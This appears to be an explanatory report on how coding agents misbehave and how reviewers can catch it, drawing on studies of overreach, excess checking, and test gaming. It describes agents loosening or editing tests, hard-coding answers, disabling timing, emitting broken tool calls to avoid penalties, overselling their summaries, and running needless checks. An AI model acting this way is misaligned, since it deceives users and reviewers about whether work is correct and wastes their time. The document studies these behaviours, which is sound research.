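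The researchers expect logs to capture overreach and instruction violations better than small coding mistakes, because users are more likely to complain about them. But their results suggest that logs also miss a lot of overreach. Where a resolution was visible, users took over from the agent in 13.33% of overreach cases, a higher share than for any other problem. The researchers suggest this is because undoing the extra work is easier than explaining to the agent what to remove.

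The second pass also discarded roughly 2,060 records in which the agent had done something unrequested but the user hadn't visibly objected, more than the roughly 1,640 cases of overreach that remained. Some of the users who didn't object were probably happy with the extra work, while others may have removed it silently or never noticed it. The 10.20% figure is therefore the share of recorded complaints that involve overreach, and it doesn't measure how often agents make unrequested changes.

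### How much of the agent's code users keep

Comparing the code an agent wrote with the code the developer saved to the project can reveal some silent corrections. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The study of breakdowns took 5,785 of its sessions from the same dataset, and Transluce drew its public sessions from it too, so the three studies aren't independent.

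The researchers replayed each agent's edits in order and checked which lines reached the developer's commit. If an agent writes 100 lines and later overwrites 10, and the developer deletes another 30, the survival rate is 60%. In the September 2026 version of the dataset, the rate was 59.4%.

The lost code includes failed attempts and ideas the user changed their mind about, as well as overreach. Users didn't necessarily approve of the code that survived, because people can commit code they haven't read. The true survival rate is probably lower, because the logs are missing when a user abandons an agent's work completely. But a developer might reuse a deleted idea in another form. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand and found that in 92 of them the code didn't reappear in any form.

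In sessions with Claude Code, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts. They interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how the human and the agent divided the coding. Together, interruptions and pushback affected 50.2% of prompts. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns.

Users often interrupted an agent just after it finished its plan and before it began editing. The command for leaving planning mode was the last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns, although it made up only 0.1% of all agent actions. Users who catch overreach at this stage have no edits to undo.

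These figures don't mean that agents get half of their work wrong, because the definition of pushback includes users who change their own minds, for example by deciding to skip the tests. A small language model classified the messages, and its labels for whether a message was pushback matched those of human experts 79% of the time. Tang and colleagues used a stricter method and found only about five breakdowns per 100 messages in command-line sessions, partly because they excluded problems that didn't materially hold up the user's work.

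Several results have changed since the first version of the dataset in April 2026:

| | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 205 | 707 |
| Sessions that used Claude Code | 85% | 68.8% |
| Agent-written lines that reached a commit | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| User turns with pushback or an interruption | 44% | 50.2% |

The higher survival rate might mean that agents have improved, but the dataset also more than tripled in size and now covers a different mix of people, projects and agents. The increase in pushback is also uncertain, because the rate stayed fairly stable over time within the September data.

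The new version also gives a smaller estimate of the security problems in agent-written code. Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic scanner on the commits. In the April version, commits written almost entirely by agents introduced about nine times as many potential vulnerabilities per line as human-written ones. In the September version, the ratio was about 3.8 (0.47 per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12).

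### Extra tests and checks

Agents also run tests and other checks that nobody asked for. This does less damage than an unwanted edit but is easier to measure. Luo, Liu and colleagues studied this excess checking, which they call over-defence, in *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (October 2026). They used pairs of instructions in which one stated how much checking to do, such as running a particular test file once, and the other left the agent to judge.

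The researchers gave 48 such tasks to four recent models. A program then checked the commands in each run against fixed rules, which were stricter when the instruction had set a limit.

| Model | Excess checking, limit stated | Excess checking, no limit stated | No limit stated, leaving out full-suite runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.6% | 64.0% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.7% | 78.5% | 25.7% |
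| GLM-5.3 | 3.4% | 82.6% | 31.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21.4% | 97.9% | 43.2% |

Three of the four models nearly always respected a stated limit, which helps users who are willing to write one. The middle column overstates the excess because the rules counted any run of the project's whole test suite as excessive. One instruction asked the agent to see whether the tests passed now, which many developers would take to mean all the tests. The last column is a fairer measure of clear excess.

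*ParanoiaEval*, from an overlapping team, measured unnecessary precautions more broadly, using 200 pairs of tasks that differed in one fact, such as whether the user had called a version final. When the stated fact made a precaution unnecessary, agents still took it in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs, depending on the model and the tool it ran in. Such precautions lowered developers' satisfaction by 1.27 points on a five-point scale. Models that completed more tasks weren't reliably better at avoiding them.

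Luo and colleagues explain why training on outcomes doesn't remove excess checking. Once the requested test has passed, an agent can either finish or run the test again. Both choices normally lead to the same successful result and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour finishing. The researchers call this point a silent fork. In their experiments, the four models' runs with excess checking succeeded 98.8% to 100% of the time, compared with 100% for their other runs. The runs with excess checking took about 1.46 times as long as runs of the same task with proportionate checking.

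By the same logic, training on tests wouldn't discourage a model from adding an unnecessary compatibility layer that passed all the tests. However, the experiment is weak evidence about unrequested edits, because the first excessive action left the project's files unchanged in 89% to 100% of the four models' runs with excess checking, depending on the model.

The researchers tried to fix this by rewarding only runs that succeeded without doing more than was asked, but a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, showed no improvement after 12 rounds of training. Successful runs with no excess work are rare in long tasks. A model with a 50% chance of restraint at each of five points will show restraint at all five only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). On tasks with no stated limit, every attempt earned the same reward in 71% of the groups that training compared, so the model had nothing to learn from those groups.

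The researchers propose ForkDPO, which trains the model on single decisions. It finds the first excessive action in a successful run, has the model generate alternatives from the same point, and trains the model to prefer one that does only the required work. Other training pairs teach the model to run a required check instead of finishing early. On tasks with no stated limit, the rate of excess checking fell from 70.3% to 58.9%, and the median run time fell from 143 seconds to 90. When the researchers placed the pairs at random points instead, the rate fell only to 67.7%.

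The pairs about required checks were essential. In an earlier experiment without them, the model skipped the required check in up to 11.9% of runs on one set of test tasks. ForkDPO barely changed how often the model ran the full test suite (53.6% before, 52.6% after).

This is a modest improvement in one small model, and it may not carry over to overreach. Luo and colleagues warn that behaviour the training pairs don't cover, including edits outside the scope of the task, can increase. They also studied only tasks where the instruction and the code determine how much checking is enough. The shop needs its compatibility layer only if someone outside the shop calls `delivery_charge`, and the agent may have no way to find that out except by asking.

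## Telling trained-in gaming from ordinary mistakes

A user who finds a loosened test or an unwanted compatibility layer can see what the agent changed but usually not why. Researchers with full session logs often can't tell either. Tang and colleagues could not determine a cause for 48.17% of the inaccurate self-reports they found, a much higher share than for breakdowns in general.

Take the £50 delivery test that an agent loosened from `== 0` to `>= 0`. At least six things could have led to that edit:

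| Explanation | How it could lead to the loosened test | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | The agent can't find the missing equals sign | It also fails similar tasks that offer no shortcut |
| Vague request | The user asked only for passing tests | A clearer request prevents the edit |
| Lost context | A rule against editing tests dropped out of a long session | The agent obeys the rule early on and breaks it later |
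| Habit copied from human code | Hurried programmers loosen tests too | The model does it before any reinforcement learning |
| The product's instructions | The software around the model tells it to finish without asking | The same model behaves differently in another product |
| Strategy strengthened by training | Weakened tests earned reward | The habit grows during training |

Several of these explanations can apply to the same edit. A model might learn to game tests from human code, training might strengthen the habit, and the model might still game tests only when a task is too hard.

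Training can also turn honest mistakes into habits. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 recorded attempts from the training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding model. In 19.4% of them, the code passed its tests but behaved differently from the real fix in a case that the bug report described. Some of those attempts were probably honest mistakes, but a model trained on them still learns to stop once its code passes the tests.

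### Code that fails just outside its tests

A user can look for special-cased code by trying new inputs after the agent has finished, much as *SpecBench* does with held-out tests, but code with an ordinary mistake can also fail on new inputs.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) looked at how well held-out tests separate gaming from ordinary mistakes. The researchers gave three commercial agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Each agent worked in a folder with the problem, a test script and a file of test cases, all of which it could edit. The researchers held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem. They also had language models judge the finished code and checked for edits to the test files. Then they reviewed the flagged solutions by hand.

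Fourteen solutions passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were reward hacks. Three were heuristics, partial solutions that work for many inputs but not in general. In one of these, Claude Code solved the problem properly for inputs up to 3 and printed 0 for anything larger, reasoning that most large test cases probably had that answer. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Each of those four failed only one held-out test, so a single failure is weaker evidence of gaming than several.

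Held-out tests also missed some bad code. Three of Claude Code's heuristics passed all of them because the problem's test cases were too similar. A user who tries new inputs should therefore vary the kind of input, not just the numbers.

The check for edited test files was a worse indicator of gaming. On problems with sound tests, it flagged six runs, all by Gemini CLI, and the submitted code was correct in every one. In five, the agent deleted the test files after passing, apparently as routine cleanup. In the sixth, it changed the test script because of a suspected fault and removed the time limit in the process.

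The model judges agreed most closely with the human reviewers. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and had no known misses. But the reviewers read few of the solutions that no detector had flagged, so they could have missed some hacks. Contest solutions are also short, and judges have done much worse on changes that span several files.

| | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
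|---|---|---|---|
| **145 problems with sound tests** | | | |
| Hard-coded answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Edited the test files while working | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Deleted the test files after passing | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
| **9 problems with faulty tests** | | | |
| Hard-coded answers | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

Agents rarely hard-coded answers when the tests were sound (0.7% is a single problem), but often did when the tests were faulty. One faulty test accepted only 20250126, although any positive whole number was correct. An agent that hard-coded 20250126 may have solved the actual problem, so the bottom row probably includes both gaming and sensible responses to a bad test.

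The same experiments give limited evidence on whether the coding product causes the gaming. GPT-5 gamed tests about as often in Codex as in a plain research setup, which suggests that Codex's instructions weren't responsible. On the nine problems with faulty tests, Sonnet 4 gamed tests more often in the plain setup than in Claude Code, but that sample is too small for a firm conclusion.

### Tests that contradict the specification

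*ImpossibleBench* (2025), a benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, alters the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written specification. One task asks for a function that counts certain whole numbers in a range. For one range the right answer is 2, but the altered test requires 3. A correct function fails, so any solution that passes must have violated the specification.

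One kind of alteration, "one-off", changes a single expected answer. The other, "conflicting", keeps the original test and adds another that contradicts it. Of the tasks from SWE-bench, the researchers kept only those where the original programmer's fix failed the altered tests. Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. The researchers instructed them not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification.

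These were the cheating rates on the one-off SWE-bench tasks in autumn 2025:

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% |
| o3 | 39% |

Cheating rates depend heavily on the task. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks but on 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which fit in a single file.

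Lack of skill alone can't explain these passes, since even a more skilful programmer would have failed the tests by working honestly. Vague instructions explain some cheating, because an agent told only to "pass all tests" and "follow the specification" has to disobey one instruction when the two conflict. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate reached 92% with looser instructions and fell to 1% with the strictest.

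Some violations are also easy to sympathise with. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly fixed a bug in the software library scikit-learn, identified the altered test as wrong, changed it despite the ban, and reported the change in its summary. Gabor and colleagues point out that this is arguably what a user would want if there were no ban. GPT-5's answer to another task is harder to defend. The tests required one value to equal two different pieces of text, so GPT-5 created a special value that counts as equal to any text.

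*ImpossibleBench* does not establish where the behaviour comes from. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's used a wider range of tricks, and the researchers take this as a sign that model size alone is unlikely to be the cause. Differences in training could explain the pattern, as could many other differences in what the companies do.

A newer experiment shows that some models still cheat on impossible tasks. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) ran five models on 20 such tasks in September and October 2026, with 120 attempts per model. The models split into two groups, and GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its attempts. That isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's 76%, because the tasks were different. Neither figure is an estimate of how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where tests seldom contradict the request.

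A developer can use the same method by putting one wrong expected value into a test in a copy of her project, asking for a fix, and seeing whether the agent reports the problem.

### Hiding the check or blocking the shortcut

If an agent games a test, hiding the test should change what it does. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost nothing. This is weaker evidence about motive than it seems, because an agent that can't see the tests is unlikely to produce the wrong answers they require, whether or not it intends to cheat.

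Blocking a shortcut on a solvable task is more informative, because the agent can still do the work. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on such tasks. One task was to extract certain entries from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps to do properly. OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers in a neighbouring folder and copied them in two steps. When Thaman removed the folder, o3 did the task properly, which shows that it already had the skill when it took the shortcut.

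Across all models and tasks, measures like this reduced shortcuts from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while the success rate fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. So the models probably didn't need most of the shortcuts they took, though some may have failed anyway.

Difficulty also matters. When Thaman made the honest work harder and left the same shortcuts available, all 13 models took shortcuts more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8% and o3 from 11.8% to 19.6%. Shortcuts therefore don't divide neatly into lack of skill and gaming, since a model may know how to do a job but take the shortcut because the job is laborious.

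### What the agent writes about its shortcut

An agent sometimes states the shortcut outright in its visible reasoning, and a user who can open the session log can look for this. In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* described several cases from o3. In one, o3 was asked to write a fast program and wrote one that fetched the answer the scoring system had already calculated. It also disabled part of the timing so that the program seemed to finish almost instantly. The researchers then asked o3 ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

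That makes a misunderstanding unlikely in this case, although on some other tasks o3 consistently thought its hacks were what the user wanted. An early version of o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on METR's general software tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, where the model could see the whole scoring program, and it happened in every run of one of those tasks.

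METR inferred that o3 had learned to cheat in training, because no reward depended on its score in METR's evaluation and the tasks presumably resembled the ones OpenAI had trained it on. The inference is reasonable, but METR couldn't inspect the training. Human programmers who worked on METR's tasks had a cash incentive to score well, and METR knew of only one who had hacked in a similar way. This is some evidence against the idea that the models were imitating people, though people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

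The lack of a stated reason in the log is only weak evidence that a shortcut was an ordinary mistake. In Thaman's experiments, among models that show their reasoning, 72% of shortcut runs included an explicit rationale and 28% did not. The rationales also tended to sound like ordinary efficiency. One model made up plausible accuracy figures for a report because, given the time constraints, it "should prioritize producing a valid submission".

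A model's stated reasoning can make gaming look legitimate. In one *ImpossibleBench* task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to make the web framework Django stop relying on an outdated setting name. Its first version correctly gave the new name priority. The altered test required priority for the old name, so the model reversed the order and justified this as backward compatibility. A second model that checked the work accepted the explanation. The researchers couldn't tell whether Opus 4.1 had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. The order of events is better evidence here than the explanation, because the model wrote correct code first and changed it only after the test failed.

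Asking a model in general terms whether it would cheat is nearly useless. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* also presented each model with 200 written dilemmas, and GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut. In the coding tasks, three of the models cheated in a total of 264 cases and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 (27%).

### Comparing a model before and after training

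The best evidence about the effect of training comes from testing the same model at different stages of training, which only developers and researchers can do. Several experiments have found that hacking increases as training proceeds.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small models on number puzzles that they could cheat at, then tested them on unrelated programming problems. The hacking rate of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after reinforcement learning. Part of the increase came from an earlier training step, in which the models learned from example solutions.

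Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Its hacking rate rose from 3% to 38% on held-out impossible tasks from LiveCodeBench, but only slightly on impossible tasks from SWE-bench. They also trained versions of the model to follow written rules, including one against ever gaming an evaluation. Those versions still learned to hack the coding tasks, even when about a quarter of the training rewarded them for following the rules in conversation. However, every coding task in the experiment was hackable, a much higher share than a company would normally allow.

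To show that the loophole causes gaming, rather than coding practice in general, researchers need a control group. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* describes such experiments with Qwen3-4B, a small model that could overwrite the tests used to grade it. Before training, the model tried this trick in about 0.1% of attempts. After training with the loophole open, it used the trick to pass wrong code about 79% of the time. Training on the same problems with the loophole closed left the rate near zero. This is strong causal evidence, although it covers only one small model and one trick.

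In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model invented documents describing possible hacks, then trained it on coding environments from the company's real production training. The model learned to hack, and according to Thaman's summary, the habit spread to deception and sabotage-like behaviour in some evaluations, though certain countermeasures reduced this. The experiment shows that real training tasks can reinforce hacking in a model that knows about the hacks. It doesn't show how often a model would discover them without the documents, though gpt-oss-20b did so in a later experiment by Khursheed and colleagues.

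Thaman compared two finished models that share the same initial training. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek refined mostly with example answers, took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight to reinforcement learning, took them in 13.9%. Thaman cautions that all of the later training differed between the two, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. DeepSeek-V3's rates on individual groups of tasks, between 0.4% and 0.8%, also don't seem to fit the described sample. Ten versions of a six-step task give 60 results, so a single shortcut would be 1.7%.

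Together, these experiments leave little doubt that reinforcement learning can create and strengthen test gaming, but they can't show that it caused a particular bad edit by a commercial model.

### What Cursor's model learned from live users

Some of the clearest accounts of trained-in gaming come from Cursor, which trains its coding model, Composer, partly on how real users respond. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes collecting users' reactions to the current version, turning them into rewards, and releasing an updated model as often as every five hours.

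Composer reads files and runs programs by issuing commands called tool calls, which must be correctly formed. Cursor originally discarded any training example with a broken tool call. Composer could therefore avoid a negative reward on a task it was likely to fail by issuing a broken call, and it learned to do so. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward.

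A user could hardly have recognised a broken tool call or a clarifying question as gaming, since the first looks like an ordinary mistake and the second seems polite. Cursor could see the pattern only because it had data from many sessions and knew how its own reward worked.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated grader, so each attempted hack serves as a bug report. This holds for problems that users notice, but a silent fallback that nobody spots would do well on two of Cursor's published measures, which include whether an edit stays in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied reply.

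Cursor has also seen gaming in its simulated training, and *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the workarounds became more sophisticated as the model improved. When asked to rewrite a deleted function, Composer recovered part of the original from a leftover type-checker file. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents that found the published fix for a bug and copied it. It is somewhat reassuring that both companies caught these cases during training, but when Xiaomi deliberately searched for exploits, it also found many that it had never observed in training.

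### One bug report, worked through

Suppose a customer of the example shop buys a £50 lamp with the discount code SUMMER20, pays £40, returns the lamp and gets £50 back. The developer traces the error to a function that an agent wrote two weeks earlier, when she had asked it to "get the refund tests passing":

```python
def refund(price, code):
    if code == "SPRING10":
        return price * 0.9
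    return price
```

The only test with a discount uses SPRING10, and the function fails with any other code, as it would if the agent had written a special case to pass the test. But the function works for a lamp at any price, so the agent didn't simply copy the expected answer of £45. It might have believed that SPRING10 was the shop's only code.

The session log makes that unlikely. A few minutes before writing the function, the agent had read a file listing both codes, and the session was too short for the file to have dropped out of its working memory. Its first version looked up the discount in that file and would have handled every code. The test failed because the file stores 10% as 10 rather than 0.1, which produced a refund of minus £450. The agent then replaced the lookup with the line about SPRING10. In its reasoning it wrote only "simplify the discount handling", and in its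 closing message it wrote that refunds now take discounts into account.

Dividing by 100 would have fixed the first version, and an agent that could write that version could almost certainly have made the fix. To check, the developer restores the old code and repeats the request ten times. The agent writes SPRING10 into the function in four runs and solves the problem properly in the other six. She then changes the test to use SUMMER20 and runs the request ten more times. Now three runs have SUMMER20 written into the function and none has SPRING10, so the hard-coded discount code changes with the test. Finally, she adds "refunds must work for every discount code" to the request, and the agent solves the problem properly in all ten runs.

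The agent very likely fitted its code to the test after an honest attempt had failed. Her vague request probably contributed, since adding one sentence to it prevented the problem. The agent had the information to see that other customers would get the wrong refund, but it never mentioned this, so it is unclear whether it registered the problem. Reinforcement learning on tests is a plausible source of the habit, because it readily produces the same pattern in experiments. But a hurried human programmer might have written the same line, and the model may have learned it from one. She has good grounds to report that the agent fitted its code to a test, but she doesn't have good grounds to report that training taught it to.

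## The work of reviewing code that looks right

The developer who traced the SUMMER20 refund had the session log and repeated the agent's task 30 times. A reviewer normally has only the pull request, and may have several others to review.

### What a green, tidy pull request used to mean

A cue such as passing tests helps a reviewer only if wrong changes show it less often than right ones. Suppose that 80 of 100 changes are right and 20 are wrong, and that 90% of the right ones pass the project's tests but only 30% of the wrong ones do. Then 72 right changes and 6 wrong ones pass, so a passing change has about an 8% chance of being wrong, compared with 20% for all changes. Now suppose the coding model has learned to get wrong code through the tests, and 90% of the wrong changes pass as well. Then 72 right changes and 18 wrong ones pass, so a passing change has the same 20% chance of being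 wrong as any other change, and the test results don't help the reviewer.

Training on tests also makes more of a model's code correct. Suppose a model got 95 of 100 changes right, and 90% of both the correct and the wrong changes passed the tests. Only 5% of the passing changes would be wrong. The test results wouldn't help a reviewer tell correct changes from wrong ones, but she would be less likely to approve a wrong change than before the training.

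A new test that comes with a fix is better evidence if it failed on the old code, as the shop's £50 test did. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) checked this for agents' merged fixes meant to speed up programs. In 17 of 28 cases, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code. This isn't necessarily gaming, since a test of what a program does should pass before and after a speed-up. But such a test doesn't show the reviewer whether the program got faster, and 9 of 30 merged fixes brought no significant gain or made things worse.

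Tidy code used to be a sign of care because it took a person time to write. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) makes the same argument about academic papers, where reviewers treated clear prose as a sign of clear thought. A coding model can produce sensible names and short functions with almost no extra computation, whether or not the logic is right. The SUMMER20 refund function, for example, was four neat lines. A model can do this without gaming tests, because it can learn good style by imitating good code.

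A confident description of a code change is also less reliable than it used to be. A colleague who writes "tested with every discount code" risks her reputation if the claim is false, and the reviewer can ask her about it. An agent risks nothing by exaggerating, and Transluce's judge found overselling in about a third of public coding sessions. Reviewers can adjust for this if they know who wrote the code. Most respondents to the survey in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less. But developers interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said they found it hard to decide how deeply to review when they didn't know how the author had used AI.

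Bad signs are still informative. A failing test or a messy function remains a good reason to look harder.

### What it costs to catch the same share of faults

Suppose the shop receives 100 changes from an experienced colleague and 100 from an agent, and all of them pass the tests. Four of the colleague's changes and ten of the agent's are wrong. A quick review takes 12 minutes and catches half of the wrong changes. A careful review, in which the reviewer runs the program and tries new inputs, takes an hour and catches 90%.

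| | Colleague, quick reviews | Agent, quick reviews | Agent, mixed reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong changes | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Quick reviews | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| Careful reviews | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| Wrong changes that escape | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Review time | 20 hours | 20 hours | 80 hours |

The reviewer has to examine 75 of the agent's 100 changes carefully to let only two wrong ones through. On average, those 75 include 7.5 wrong changes, of which 0.75 get through, and the other 25 include 2.5 wrong changes, of which 1.25 get through. Review takes 60 hours longer than for the colleague, or 36 minutes more per change. The team still saves time overall if the agent saves more than 36 minutes of writing per change, but the author gets that time while the reviewer works longer.

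Gaming can increase review time even if an agent makes no more mistakes than a person. Suppose the agent also gets only four changes wrong, but its faults fit the tests so well that a quick review catches 20% of them instead of half. The reviewer now needs about 43 careful reviews to keep the number of missed faults down to two, and total review time rises from 20 hours to about 54.

She could save much of that time if she knew which changes to examine carefully, but *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) suggests that they are hard to identify. It tracked 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that the ones that later needed a fix had looked nearly the same as the others when merged. The clearest warning sign within a project was the number of commits in the pull request.

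### What maintainers rejected after the tests had passed

In March 2026, METR published a study of how well passing tests predict a maintainer's approval. It used agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had screened for unfair tests. METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes on GitHub without being told where each one came from.

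Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI-written changes by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated test score, compared with 34.9 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests, even allowing for the noise in their decisions. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, though one strict reviewer could account for much of the pytest figure.

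The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes didn't fix the problem or contained bugs, some broke other code, and some were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. METR charts the reasons for each model but doesn't give an overall percentage for functional errors.

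Maintainers flagged more functional errors in test-passing code from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The special-casing that Anthropic reported in Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have contributed, but that model also had more passing changes to review (51, compared with 30), and METR recorded what was wrong with the changes, not why the agents made the mistakes. With Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the problems shifted towards code quality and then became less common. The quality complaints also show that people who knew the project often found the agents' code untidy.

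METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and couldn't revise its work after feedback, whereas a human contributor normally would. METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems. The maintainers had no CI, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The tasks were small, with human solutions that changed about 17 lines on average.

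The five models date from mid-2024 to late 2025. Today's models may do considerably better, but nobody appears to have repeated the study with them. The closest newer work is *SWE-Gate* (2026), a benchmark of 303 tasks from 75 repositories. It turns reviewers' requirements, such as compatibility with existing code, into separate tests. These tests check more than the original ones do, but they can't replace a maintainer, who may notice problems that no test covers.

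### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company was pushing its developers to use AI, and in June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

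The company reached its target in April 2026. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests that month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Merged pull requests per engineer, the company's own measure, rose 2.31-fold. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The researchers' main estimate, which accounts for changes that affected everyone, is that AI raised a developer's output about 1.46-fold. They are less sure of the size of the effect than of its direction, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

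Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Review changed as a result:

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

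The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The records don't show whether reviewers who approved without comment had read the code carefully or only glanced at the green mark.

When people did review AI-authored changes, the time from first human review to merge was about 20% longer than for other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Reviewers wrote about 9% more comments, but the changes went through no extra rounds of revision. The slowest tenth of pull requests with written human review took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, up from about 63 before the surge. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by letting more work bypass human reviewers, not by reviewing each change faster.

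Some people would welcome that shift. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human inspection, and calls SWE-bench results the most direct evidence of their ability. METR's study weakens this argument, because maintainers rejected so many changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. The company's experience supports it better, since failures did not visibly rise with less human review.

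### Why flat revert rates are reassuring, and what they miss

At a company that had cut its written human review almost in half, reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of pull requests. That share should have risen if agents were routinely getting badly broken code past the tests. Developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository soon after merging an AI-authored change, but they were also more likely to open a new feature there, by almost the same margin, so they seem to have been doing more work in general rather than more cleanup in particular.

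This is good evidence against the strongest claims of harm, that code from agents breaks so often that the extra output is worthless. The merge rate is weaker evidence because code is easier to merge when reviewers ask for less.

Reverts are a poor measure of faults that are hard to notice, because someone has to spot the fault, trace it to a particular change and undo that change instead of patching it. The café's faulty invoice could go unnoticed for a month, and then someone would probably fix it by correcting the price table, not by reverting the change. The study by He and colleagues looked only for follow-up fixes by the original author within 7 and 14 days, so it would miss that fix too. They acknowledge that their measures don't capture hidden defects, incidents or code that is becoming harder to maintain.

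The number of failures can also grow while the failure rate holds steady or falls. The researchers estimate that AI use raised reverts per developer about 1.4-fold and pull requests of all kinds 1.8-fold, so the company had more reverts to deal with even though the revert rate fell.

*Who Finishes the Job?* found a modest difference in how often merged agent and human pull requests in public repositories later needed a fix. The odds were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests. If 10 of every 100 human changes needed a fix, about 15 of every 100 agent changes would. The agent that made the original change also supplied 69.6% of the fixes, so people didn't have to write most of them. A team's results may depend on which agent it uses, because *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that, on several measures of quality and maintenance, agents differed more from one another than from people.

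### Review time, and changes that nobody reviews

Researchers rarely know how many minutes a reviewer spends reading, so they usually measure the time until a merge, which includes days when the pull request is waiting. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, the Harvard researchers Fiona Chen and James Stratton found that the average time to review and merge a pull request rose 49% with AI, from 7.03 days to 10.48. Comments per pull request rose 35%. Developers produced 30% more code, but the researchers found no statistically significant increase in completed software.

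The evidence is mixed on whether AI-generated code takes more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no difference at their company. In a Linux Foundation survey, people who use AI to review code said it cut their review time by more than 40%, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026).

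*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also finds that human bottlenecks limit the gains from faster coding. It estimates an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. A value this far below 1 means the two are poor substitutes, so a team short of reviewers can't make up for the shortage by generating more code.

None of these studies separates test gaming from other faults. A reviewer may lose the same amount of time whether an agent fitted its code to a test or misunderstood the request, and the pull request records the delay but not its cause.

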